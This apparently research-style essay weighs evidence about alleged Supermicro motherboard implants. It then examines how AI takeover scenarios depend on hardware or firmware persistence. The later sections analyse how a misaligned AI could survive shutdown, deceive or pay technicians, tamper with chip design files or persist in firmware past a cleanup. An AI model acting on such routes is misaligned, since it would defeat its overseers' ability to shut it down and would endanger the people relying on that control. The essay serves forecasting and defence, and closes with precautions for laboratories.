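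The team found no suspicious chips but did find oddities. According to Hudson's talk, the labels printed on the board didn't always match the parts beside them, and at least one component was attached to a pad meant for testing. An X-ray showed this component was an inductor, an ordinary coil that can't run a program. Supermicro also leaves empty spaces on its boards so it can fit different parts in different versions. Without the plans, an outsider can't easily tell which of these features the designers intended.

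This makes mistakes likely. An examiner might take a harmless coil for an implant, or dismiss an implant as another harmless substitution. FitzPatrick pointed out in Securing Hardware's *Do I Have a Hardware Implant?* that nobody had published a description of a real implant for examiners to look for. He thought an expert might notice something odd on a board, but said this "won't be conclusive".

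Boing Boing's *Bunnie Huang's tour-de-force explanation of how hardware implants and supply chain hacks* (2019) reports the hardware engineer's view that an implant needn't look different from a normal component. Huang used this as an argument against Bloomberg's reporting, because its sources had described recognisable implants. But it also weakens Schneier's argument, since examiners are less likely to photograph something they can't recognise.

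River Loop warned that a perfect result for one board gives no assurance about the next ten thousand. That is right for a buyer who needs every machine to be clean, but too pessimistic about mass tampering, because one clean board is some evidence that others from the same production run are clean too. Checking every board this way would be far too slow, though, and faster checks are crude. River Loop repeats a story from an online forum about a credit card company that weighed every device it received and still found that this wasn't enough.

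### Measuring the power wiring

Measuring the wiring that carries power around the board might be faster. Most added chips need power, and connecting one slightly changes how the wiring responds to electrical signals of different frequencies. *PDNPulse* (Zhu, Shan and colleagues, 2022) measures this response with the board switched off and compares it with that of genuine boards. It treats the board as suspect if the difference is larger than the normal variation between genuine boards.

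The researchers made five genuine copies of a small commercial board, the Arduino Due, and five copies with added chips. The method correctly distinguished the genuine boards from the modified ones in all ten cases. It also detected a microcontroller of a type that had been used to attack a firewall. The probes cost about $20 each, but they must be connected to a laboratory instrument.

Five detections out of five is encouraging, but too small a sample to estimate the detection rate precisely. A method that caught only 55% of altered boards would catch five in a row about one time in 20. Server motherboards are also much more complicated than an Arduino. Hudson's implant would be a harder test, because it would have no connection of its own to the power supply. The method needs genuine boards for comparison. Zhu and colleagues also exclude changes inside a chip, which usually take a microscope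 to find.

A different kind of power measurement can test what a chip is doing. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, recorded a microcontroller's power use while it encrypted data. They trained a neural network on normal recordings to flag unusual ones. The network flagged 93.2% of recordings made after several malicious changes to the firmware, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

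The results for individual changes were much more uneven. The network detected nearly every recording with an added delay, about 53% of those where the firmware altered one bit of the output, and none of those with a hidden command that the test never used. All the recordings came from one microcontroller in a single session. An implant that waits for a secret signal would be like the unused hidden command, so this method would probably miss it too.

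### The chance that nobody would have heard

Schneier's argument depends on four quantities:

- n is the number of boards that people have examined.
- f is the share of those boards that somebody has tampered with.
- s is the chance that an examiner spots the tampering on an altered board.
- d is the chance that a find becomes public.

One examination produces a public specimen only if the board is altered, the examiner notices, and the news gets out. The chance of all three is f × s × d. The chance that a single examination produces nothing public is therefore 1 − f·s·d, and the chance that n independent examinations all produce nothing is

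(1 − f·s·d)^n

The inputs below are illustrative because nobody has counted the examinations or measured how often examiners would spot a realistic implant. All three cases assume 10,000 examined boards and a 50% chance of spotting an implant.

| Case | Share altered (f) | Chance a find becomes public (d) | Average number of public finds | Chance of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass tampering, finders speak | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.7% |
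| Mass tampering, finders mostly stay quiet | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 61% |
| A few targeted machines | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 99.5% |

If people who find implants would report them, the lack of a public specimen is strong evidence against mass tampering. It is almost no evidence against tampering with a few targeted machines, even if every finder would go public, because examiners would probably never come across one of those machines.

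Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much this should change someone's opinion. Suppose a person starts with a 10% belief in mass tampering and a 90% belief that there was none. If there was none, silence is certain (ignoring hoaxes and false alarms). In the first case, the revised probability is

(0.1 × 0.0067) / (0.1 × 0.0067 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.0007

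or less than 0.1%. Replacing 0.0067 with 0.61 for the second case gives about 6%. The same silence nearly eliminates the idea in one case and leaves more than half of the original belief in the other, and the only difference is d.

The result also depends on n, the number of examinations, and 10,000 may be too high if only careful teardowns count. With 100 examinations, the chance of silence in the first case rises from 0.7% to 95%. But a change to the board's design could affect far more than one board in 1,000. If one in ten were altered, 100 examinations would reduce the chance of silence to 0.6%. Schneier's argument is therefore strongest against the version of the claim in which several factories added the chip to every board they made.

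### Who would have spoken

Believers and sceptics could agree on most of this and still disagree about d, because they imagine different people finding the implant. Sceptics think of a security researcher, who would become famous by publishing a real one, while believers think of a company worried about its share price or an intelligence agency protecting an investigation. *The Long Hack* (Tsai, 2021), a blog post named after Bloomberg's follow-up story, quotes the reporters' claim that US officials "monitored and tried to manage" the tampering. If that is true, the people most likely to find an altered board were also the least likely to show it to anyone.

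Both groups of finders exist, so d is an average across them. A value of 0.1 could mean that 1,000 of the 10,000 examinations were by people who would always publish and 9,000 by people who never would. The chance of silence would still be 61%. It depends on how many boards were examined by people who were free to talk. River Loop was evidently free to talk, since it published its method and said it had found nothing.

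Bloomberg's figure of almost 30 affected companies is also some reason to doubt a value as high as 0.1. If 30 companies had each known about an altered board and independently had a 10% chance of revealing it, the chance that all of them stayed silent would be only about 4%. With a 1% chance each, it would be about 74%. Anyone who believes the report therefore has to suppose that most of the companies never knew, that disclosure was very unlikely, or that the same thing kept them all quiet.

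A reader who commented on Schneier's 2021 post also raised a problem for the targeted version. To alter boards for one customer, a factory would need two versions of the design, special parts and different instructions for its assembly machines. The reader thought hundreds of workers would have had access to hard evidence. That number is a guess, and a worker might not recognise an unfamiliar part as an implant. But factory staff could also have supplied a specimen, and the formula omits them because it includes only people who examine boards.

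### When one order covers every find

The formula assumes that each find has an independent chance of becoming public. A single secrecy order covering all the finds would break that assumption, because if the order held, every find would stay secret, however many there were.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that such an order exists and works, and that otherwise every find becomes public. Each find on its own still has a 10% chance of becoming public, as in the second case above, but the chance of silence is now about 90% instead of 61%. Examining more boards barely lowers it. With 100,000 examinations, the chance of silence would be only 0.7% if finds became public independently, but here it would still be about 90%. After that silence, a person who initially put the probability of mass tampering at 10% would still put it at about 9%.

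This is the best reply to Schneier, but it requires a very effective order. An American order would not obviously bind a researcher in Germany or a company in Taiwan, and it couldn't bind an examiner the government had never heard of. The more widely the attackers spread their implants, the more such people would have had a chance to find one. Secrecy therefore explains the missing specimen much more convincingly if the implants were in a few boards at American government contractors than if they were in boards sold around the world.

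Examiners can also all miss the implant for the same reason. The 50% figure for s could mean that each examiner has an even chance of noticing the implant, or that there is an even chance that nobody's methods can detect it. Under the second reading, the chance of silence in the first case is about 50%, not 0.7%, because repeating an inspection that can't detect the implant doesn't help. Huang's point about implants that look like normal parts makes this a real possibility, though Bloomberg's sources said that several examiners had spotted theirs.

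### What would settle the dispute

A photograph wouldn't be enough to prove that an implant existed. A reader of Schneier's 2018 post pointed out that a picture of a part's outside shows little about what is inside, and asked why anyone should trust an unnamed source's picture more than the source's word. Gray, the podcast host, had seen photographs from a source who later retracted the story.

The most convincing discovery would be an altered board, with a documented history, that independent laboratories could take apart. They would need to show that the extra part contained a working circuit and that it changed the BMC's firmware or otherwise gave an outsider control. They would also need to rule out a hoax, since Elkins had shown how cheaply someone can add a working chip. Extra copper connections between the board's layers would be good evidence that the part was added at the factory,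 because they would be very hard to add to a finished board. A second board from the same production run with the same part would make a hoax much less likely still. Even then, investigators would need other evidence to show that the Chinese government was responsible.

Documents could settle parts of the dispute. If Amazon published its outside report on Elemental's servers, readers could check whether it mentioned malicious chips, though Bloomberg might reply that there was another report. The FBI's files would be more useful, because they could show whether the briefings that Kumar and Quinn remembered were about a real board or only a possible attack.

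No number of clean boards can prove that nobody ever altered a Supermicro server, but a few well-chosen ones could seriously weaken Bloomberg's account. Suppose outsiders obtained ten servers from an Elemental batch in which, if the story is true, every board had the chip. If each examination had an independent 50% chance of spotting it, all ten would miss it only about one time in 1,000. Ten clean results would be strong evidence against the Elemental story, but would have no bearing on the network connector that Appleboum described.

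Such servers are becoming harder to find. Clive Robinson, the commenter who suggested altering only a few boards in an order, estimated that data centres replace their equipment after three to five years. Most boards from 2015 have probably been scrapped or sold to second-hand dealers. Anyone who bought one from a dealer is probably free to take it apart and publish what they find.

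## How much a takeover scenario may rest on hardware access

In most stories of AI takeover, people at some point notice that something is wrong and try to shut the system down. The AIs in the best-known published scenarios mostly survive by copying themselves to many places, or because nobody makes a serious attempt to remove them. These scenarios make surprisingly little use of hardware implants, even though an implant might help an AI survive a shutdown and so would be convenient for an author to assume.

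### What published scenarios assume

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems gradually take over its research. In September 2027, its researchers find signs that the newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned: its goals differ from the ones they tried to give it. Agent-4 runs much of the company's cybersecurity, so it would be well placed to hide something in the servers, but it doesn't try to. It expects to design its successor, Agent-5, and can make that system loyal to itself. The researchers ask for Agent-4 to be shut down, but a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, partly because a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

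Agent-5 then gains power through ordinary lobbying and by being extremely useful to officials. It avoids an open coup because "the humans could still likely 'pull the plug' if they tried to". So shutting it down would probably have worked at that stage, and Agent-5 survives because nobody tries. In the second ending of *AI 2027*, the company learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, according to AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026).

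Hardware becomes important only later in *AI 2027*, and the AIs develop it openly. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs propose a joint successor, and they design it and its hardware as part of a treaty. By then AIs are managing factories that make a million robots a month, so they have little use for a secret chip. In the scenario's most detailed break-in, Chinese spies steal an earlier model by using an employee's login and extracting encryption keys with software, without adding a part to any server. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether their AIs would survive if OpenBrain rewrote every flash chip, because the story never reaches that point.

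In a similar story, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025), a system called U3 gains covert control of its creators' infrastructure. This doesn't require an implant, because stolen administrator passwords could be enough.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a scientist at the research institute RAND, assumes that a dangerous AI has already spread around the world or soon will. One example he cites is a 2024 threat model from the evaluation group METR, in which an AI copies itself across the internet and coordinates the copies. He then considers three ways the United States could respond quickly and on its own: setting off nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below, shutting down the internet, or releasing other AI programs to compete with the rogue one or delete it.

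He concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable. Covering even a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse might take 150 explosions, and shutting down the internet would "contain, but not eradicate" the AI. Vermeer doesn't discuss firmware or implants. The omission matters most for the deletion programs, since a program that clears an AI from a computer's disk and memory could leave malicious firmware behind. He also sets aside local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, where an intruder's ability to stay in a particular machine would matter most.

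RAND's *Infinite Potential*, published in October 2025, describes an exercise RAND ran, in which participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack. About a week into the game, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents "proliferating throughout global digital infrastructure". Here too, the agents were hard to remove because they were in so many places.

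An AI that copies itself widely has much less need for hardware implants. Suppose it has hidden 100 copies on unrelated machines, and defenders have a 99% chance of finding and deleting each one. If those chances are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one copy survives. That copy doesn't need to be able to survive a reinstall, because the defenders never reach its machine.

### What an implant could preserve

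Staying in particular machines is useful mainly to an AI that needs a lot of computing power. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has about 20% of the world's supply and uses it to run 300,000 copies of Agent-4. A copy that escaped to a few hundred stolen or rented machines would survive but be much weaker. If it could get back into OpenBrain's data centres after the cleanup, it would regain most of what it had lost.

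An implant couldn't store the AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the stolen model at about 2.5 terabytes. The BMC firmware that Markettos examined was 32 mebibytes, so the model would fill roughly 75,000 flash chips of that size. A firmware implant or an added part could preserve only a way back in. To use it, the AI would need a surviving copy elsewhere and a network connection between that copy and the implant. Defenders who kept the data centre disconnected until they had replaced the suspect boards could defeat the plan without finding the implant.

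There are two ways around this. The defenders might reload the misaligned model themselves, believing a software fault had caused the trouble. Or the implant might tamper with whatever model they installed next, much as Eclypsium altered a model's weights in memory. Such a change could be small enough to fit in a flash chip. But whoever wrote the implant would have to know in advance which weights to change in a model that might not exist yet, or at least have a way to send new instructions later.

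A scenario in which "the AI is in the hardware" needs both an undetected chip and an explanation of where the rest of the AI is, or of what the chip can do without it.

### Routes from a network to the hardware

An AI that starts with only network access can't physically modify hardware itself, so it has to change the files that other people use to make hardware, or get people or companies to do the work. The delays below are rough guesses and assume that the AI already knows what it wants to change.

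| Route | Delay | Human help | Machines it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering chip design files | Most of a year, or longer | Foundry staff, who needn't know | New servers containing that chip |
| Altering board files | Weeks to months | Factory staff, who may not know, and someone to supply the extra part | New boards from that production run |
| Hiring or deceiving people | Days to weeks for a few machines | Someone with access to each site or shipment | Servers already installed or on their way |
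| Controlling a supplier | Many months | Managers, engineers and sales staff | That supplier's future customers |

Only the people in the third row can add a part to a server that is already running in a data centre. The other routes reach a machine when somebody builds it or replaces one of its parts. An AI that used those routes would therefore have to act long before the defenders became suspicious.

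Tampering with **chip design files** is the only route that might need no accomplice. Dorschel and colleagues describe an attack that replaces one cell of a chip with another that looks the same. They allow for a remote attacker who intercepts the layout file on its way to the foundry, or who breaks into the website or storage system that receives it. The foundry's staff would then make the trojan just by following the file, and nobody could patch the chip afterwards.

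A chip designer can detect changes made to its file in transit fairly simply, by comparing a fingerprint of the file it sent with a fingerprint of the file the foundry is using. This check would not help if the file was already compromised when it was sent. Dorschel and colleagues exclude that possibility from their study by assuming that the design company's own software is sound.

*Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias, 2026) considers an attack through the software used to design chips. Engineers describe a chip in a programming language, one program turns the description into logic gates, and others arrange and wire the gates and check the result. These programs rely on many smaller pieces of software from elsewhere, including open-source code that anyone can propose changes to. If an attacker alters one of those pieces, the program that produces the gates could add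 a few that aren't in the description. Another program normally compares the gates with the description, so the attacker might have to compromise that one as well.

Hashmat and colleagues count 717 possible attacks of this general kind and rate 60 of them as highly feasible. The total is less alarming than it sounds because it counts combinations of ways into the software, stages of the design process and possible results. They implemented three attacks, all on open-source design tools. Most advanced server chips are probably designed with commercial tools, although they note that Cadence, a major supplier, also uses open-source code and has acknowledged that this could expose its products to attack. Their work makes it more plausible that someone could corrupt a chip design without visiting a factory, but they didn't measure how often a real company's checks would catch the change.

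An AI might have an advantage over human conspirators here. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a June 2025 NIST paper by Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, proposes a way to score how serious a threat becomes when attackers at different stages of chip production work together, and applies it to two case studies. According to GovWhitePapers, which summarises official papers, these are inserting a hardware trojan and stealing a design, and the threat grows when attackers combine access and knowledge. For example, someone at a foundry may be able to change a layout without knowing which change would be useful, while someone at the design company knows the circuit but can't alter the masks.

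Human conspirators in that position have to find and trust each other. An AI that had broken into both companies could combine what it found without recruiting anyone. This is an inference from the NIST framework, which Rekhi and colleagues intended to guide security spending. It is not evidence that an AI, or anyone else, has done this.

The bigger difficulty is time. An advanced chip typically spends several months in a foundry, and packaging, testing, server assembly and installation add to that. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 appears in September 2027, and December is probably the last month in which people could plausibly regain control. Even if Agent-4 altered a layout file on its first day, the chips might still be in the foundry in December. The earlier systems had more time but no reason to tamper with chips, since Kokotajlo and colleagues describe Agent-2 as mostly aligned and Agent-3 as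 misaligned but not hostile.

A slower scenario would remove this objection. Kokotajlo and colleagues think events in 2027 could plausibly unfold five times more slowly, which would stretch those three or four months to between 15 and 20 months. Altered chips could reach data centres in that time, though defenders would also have more time to notice.

**Board files.** A factory can make a batch of circuit boards much faster than a foundry can make an advanced chip. But an AI that altered the board files would still need someone to make the spy chip and load it into the assembly machines. It might order the part from a contract manufacturer under a false name and change the parts list so that the factory bought it as an ordinary component. It would also have to change the layout, the assembly instructions and the files that the inspection machines use, which may belong to different companies.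 Any company that compared its new file with an old copy would see the change. Unlike altering a chip's design, this route also leaves an extra part that a technician could find and photograph.

Paying or tricking a technician is the quickest way to reach a few chosen servers. Appleboum mentioned a man who took money to switch boxes during shipment, and a person like that doesn't have to know who is paying. An AI could pose as a manufacturer and send a maintenance contractor a compromised replacement part with instructions for fitting it. This would probably work sometimes, because contractors routinely fit parts that they can't inspect.

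The plan becomes much less promising as the number of recruits grows. If each recruit has a 2% chance of becoming suspicious and telling someone, a plan with one recruit is probably safe, but with 50 the chance that at least one talks is about 64%. FitzPatrick's remark that putting malicious hardware in 10,000 systems is first a staffing problem also applies to an AI, even one that can write to its recruits without tiring.

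An AI with money could set up a hardware supplier or take one over, as Israel did with the pagers. It would need people to sign contracts, run the factory and meet customers, though most of them could believe they were doing ordinary business. The buyer would have to choose this supplier, which takes time and can't be guaranteed.

In an easier version, the AI doesn't have to hide that it is doing the design. A company that uses its own AI to help design its chips or servers has already given it access to the files. If people at the company no longer understood the designs well enough to check them, the AI could include a back door without breaking into anything. *AI 2027* describes something close to this happening openly in 2029. This is probably the most believable way for an AI to get into hardware on a large scale, but it requires people to have already trusted the AI with a great deal.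 It therefore fits a late stage of a takeover and doesn't explain how the AI survived an early one.

### What AI has shown it can do

Every route begins with breaking into something, finding people to deceive, or understanding a complicated design. AI systems are getting very good at breaking in. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a spying campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, that used its model Claude against about 30 targets around the world. Anthropic estimated that AI agents did 80–90% of the tactical work.

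People still chose the agents' targets and approved the most important steps, and only a few of the break-ins succeeded. But the UK AI Security Institute has estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete doubles about every eight months. At that rate, agents at the end of 2026 could handle tasks more than three times as long as agents could in September 2025.

The campaign makes it more believable that an AI could get into a chip designer's file server, or gain the administrator rights needed to attack firmware. It is not evidence that an AI could alter hardware, because breaking into a network doesn't involve a foundry, an assembly line or a technician who might be suspicious of parts sent by a stranger. The campaign is also poor evidence about persistence, because the agents depended on Claude accounts that Anthropic could close.

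The evidence is much stronger for network intrusion than for hardware implants. Readers can easily accept a scenario published in 2026 in which an AI is very good at breaking into networks. If the same scenario then introduces altered motherboards in a single sentence, that step has no such evidence behind it.

### Grant it, discount it or replace it

An author or reader can grant the assumption of hardware persistence, discount it, or replace it with firmware persistence and see whether the scenario still works.

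The case for letting a scenario assume hardware implants begins with the laboratory work. Hudson ran his own code on a BMC by altering the data on one line, and Yang and colleagues had a working trojan manufactured. These results show that no physical law prevents such attacks. The remaining obstacles are mostly practical, such as reconstructing a layout, choosing the right wire or making a part reliable. Overcoming them takes knowledge and patience, and a very capable AI would have plenty of both. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare writing about such a system to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. A spectator who can't name the winning move may still be right to expect the weaker player to lose. On this view, implants shouldn't be ruled out just because human spies found them awkward.

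This is a good argument that an AI could design an implant, but a much weaker one that the implant would be in the right machines at the right time. More intelligence doesn't put a part into a locked rack, and it can speed up a foundry only if the foundry does what the AI suggests. Assuming the implant is in place is reasonable if the AI has controlled the suppliers for two years, but not if it has only had a network connection for two months.

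Kokotajlo and colleagues thought a superintelligent AI might be able to talk almost anyone into almost anything, but they weren't sure, so they gave Agent-5 only the methods of an ordinary lobbyist, used very well. The story didn't need the stronger power. An author who is unsure about implants could likewise limit the AI to more ordinary methods.

The case for discounting the assumption is mainly historical. Governments have wanted lasting access to other people's computers for decades, and they have large budgets and staff they can send into factories and warehouses. Yet the confirmed examples of spying through altered hardware involve chosen targets, and nobody has produced a board from an operation that put spying devices into servers on a production line. If these governments have either not done this or done it so rarely that no board has been found, a forecaster should give it a low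 probability until something changes.

But an AI might not share a government's reasons for restraint. A government wants its implant to stay secret for years and worries about embarrassment and retaliation. An AI trying to survive one cleanup may need the implant for only a few days and may not care what anyone finds afterwards, like the planners of the pager attack, who needed their device to work once. The historical record therefore probably understates how willing such an AI would be to use an implant. It is a better guide to how hard it would be to plant one, because the factories, the shipping and the people would be the same.

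A takeover scenario can replace the hardware implant with persistent malicious firmware and keep most of its plot. Within hours, an AI with administrator rights could write malicious code over the network to the flash chips of servers already installed. Attackers have done this with a firmware implant that faked its own removal, and Binarly showed that altered firmware could pass Supermicro's update checks. Defenders could reinstall every operating system and still have an intruder. This version doesn't require a technician to accept a parcel, and it doesn't depend on whether Bloomberg's disputed reports are true.

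Defenders can remove a firmware implant by disconnecting the machines, cutting the power and rewriting the flash chips directly, so the story needs a reason why they don't. They may not know the implant is there, since few companies inspect this firmware, or they may be in too much of a hurry. Rewriting the chips in a large data centre could take weeks, and OpenBrain's committee refused to suspend Agent-4 when a rival was two months behind. The same committee could plausibly settle for a software update.

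That seems the best of the three for most scenarios, because it relies on things people have already done and on a believable kind of haste. Hardware persistence is worth assuming only if the scenario gives the AI a long head start and some real influence over design or manufacture. Even then, the scenario should name which part the AI altered and how the AI reached it, since an added chip in one batch of boards and a trojan in every processor of a certain model would require different defences.

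### A worked estimate

A small calculation shows how much the choice affects the probability of the whole story. Suppose that everything else in a scenario has a 20% chance of happening. This covers the AI being misaligned, gaining wide control of the machines, and being able to finish its plan if it survives the cleanup. Let *h* be the chance that it survives through hardware and *f* the chance that it survives through firmware. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is

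1 − (1 − h)(1 − f)

and the chance of the whole scenario is 20% of that. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers below are only illustrations.

| Ways to survive the cleanup | Chance of surviving | Chance of the whole scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware alone, at 1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Firmware alone, at 30% | 30% | 6% |
| Either, with hardware at 1% | 30.7% | 6.1% |
| Either, with hardware at 10% | 37% | 7.4% |

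In this estimate, a scenario that depends on hardware alone is 30 times less likely than one that depends on firmware, so adding the hardware route barely changes the total. Assuming that hardware persistence is ten times more likely raises the total only from 6.1% to 7.4%. Two readers who accept the firmware route can therefore disagree strongly about implants and still nearly agree about the risk of takeover.

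It isn't realistic to treat the two routes as independent, because an AI good enough for one would probably be good at the other. Dropping that assumption makes little difference at the lower hardware figure. The total would be 6% if hardware worked only when firmware did too, and 6.2% if the two never worked together. With hardware at 10%, the range is wider, from 6% to 8%.

The firmware figure has a much larger effect, and it depends on the defenders. If they routinely rewrite flash chips directly, so that firmware persistence works only 2% of the time, the scenario has a 0.4% chance through firmware alone. Adding hardware persistence at 1% raises this to about 0.6%, and adding it at 10% raises it to about 2.4%, six times the chance through firmware alone. Hardware persistence significantly affects the forecast only after defenders have dealt with firmware, which most have not yet done.

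The calculation so far favors the hardware route because it assumes that trying it carries no risk. Tampering with a supplier or paying a technician could expose the whole plan. The AI has a 6% chance with firmware alone, and 6.14% with hardware at 1% as well. If exposure ended everything, and the hardware attempt had more than about a 2.3% chance of exposing the AI, the AI would do better not to try it. Two recruits who each had a 2% chance of talking would together exceed that threshold.

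With hardware at 10%, the AI could accept up to about a 19% risk of exposure, which corresponds to ten such recruits. An AI that could alter a chip design without recruiting anyone might face a lower risk, though someone could still detect the break-in. A careful AI might therefore well choose not to use implants even if it could make them, and an author whose scenario includes an implant should explain what the AI gains by using one instead of staying in the firmware.

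These figures also leave out survival by copying. If the AI can finish its plan from a copy elsewhere, persistence in the original machines adds even less. If the plan needs the original data centre, the AI still needs persistence there, and copying is one of the steps that persistence depends on, because the implant can't hold the model. An author should therefore decide which machines the AI needs before deciding how it stays in them.

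### Forecasts and precautions

A forecaster wants to know what will probably happen, while someone protecting a data centre wants to know which precautions are worth their cost. An attack with a 1% chance of working can be a poor basis for a scenario but still worth spending some money to prevent.

With hardware at 1% and firmware at 30%, the hardware route adds 0.14 percentage points to the risk. A precaution that halved the chance of hardware persistence would lower the total risk by 0.07 points, or about one chance in 1,400. If a takeover would do a trillion dollars of damage, which seems a low estimate, the precaution would be worth up to $700 million to society. X-raying a sample of new boards would cost far less, though it might not come close to halving the chance of hardware persistence.

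Halving the chance of firmware persistence, from 30% to 15%, would lower the total risk by almost 3 points, about 42 times as much. A laboratory with a limited budget should therefore start with firmware. It could keep clean firmware images where an intruder can't reach them, practise rewriting the flash chips, and put its BMCs on a separate network. Several of these measures would also help against ordinary criminals, so they would be useful even to a laboratory that doubts AI takeover.

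Existing proposals include precautions against hardware tampering but no claim that it is likely. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for AI laboratories takes its rules on hardware supply chains directly from NIST guidance. NIST wrote that guidance for organisations in general, so adopting it took little effort and required no prediction about what an AI would do. Thiergart and colleagues also compare outside training data with hardware components, since both can carry an attack introduced earlier in the supply chain, and warn that an attacker who used software and training data together could do more harm.

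Similar caution appears in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes building circuits into AI chips to stop them working without a valid licence. This is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. One threat it lists is a back door added during design or manufacture to get around the off-switch or misuse it. The paper suggests putting several kinds of off-switch on each chip, using different cryptographic methods and ideally including some that use no cryptography, so that an attacker who corrupted one design would still face the others.

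A trojan in an off-switch deserves more attention than an implant that only lets an intruder back in. People who are counting on the switch to end an emergency might have no other plan, so the trojan could do great harm even if it was very unlikely. It would have to be in place before the emergency began, and tampering with chips is slow but suits that kind of preparation. Designers can reduce the risk fairly cheaply before the chip is made. Once the chips are in the servers, the owner can only replace them or cut the power.
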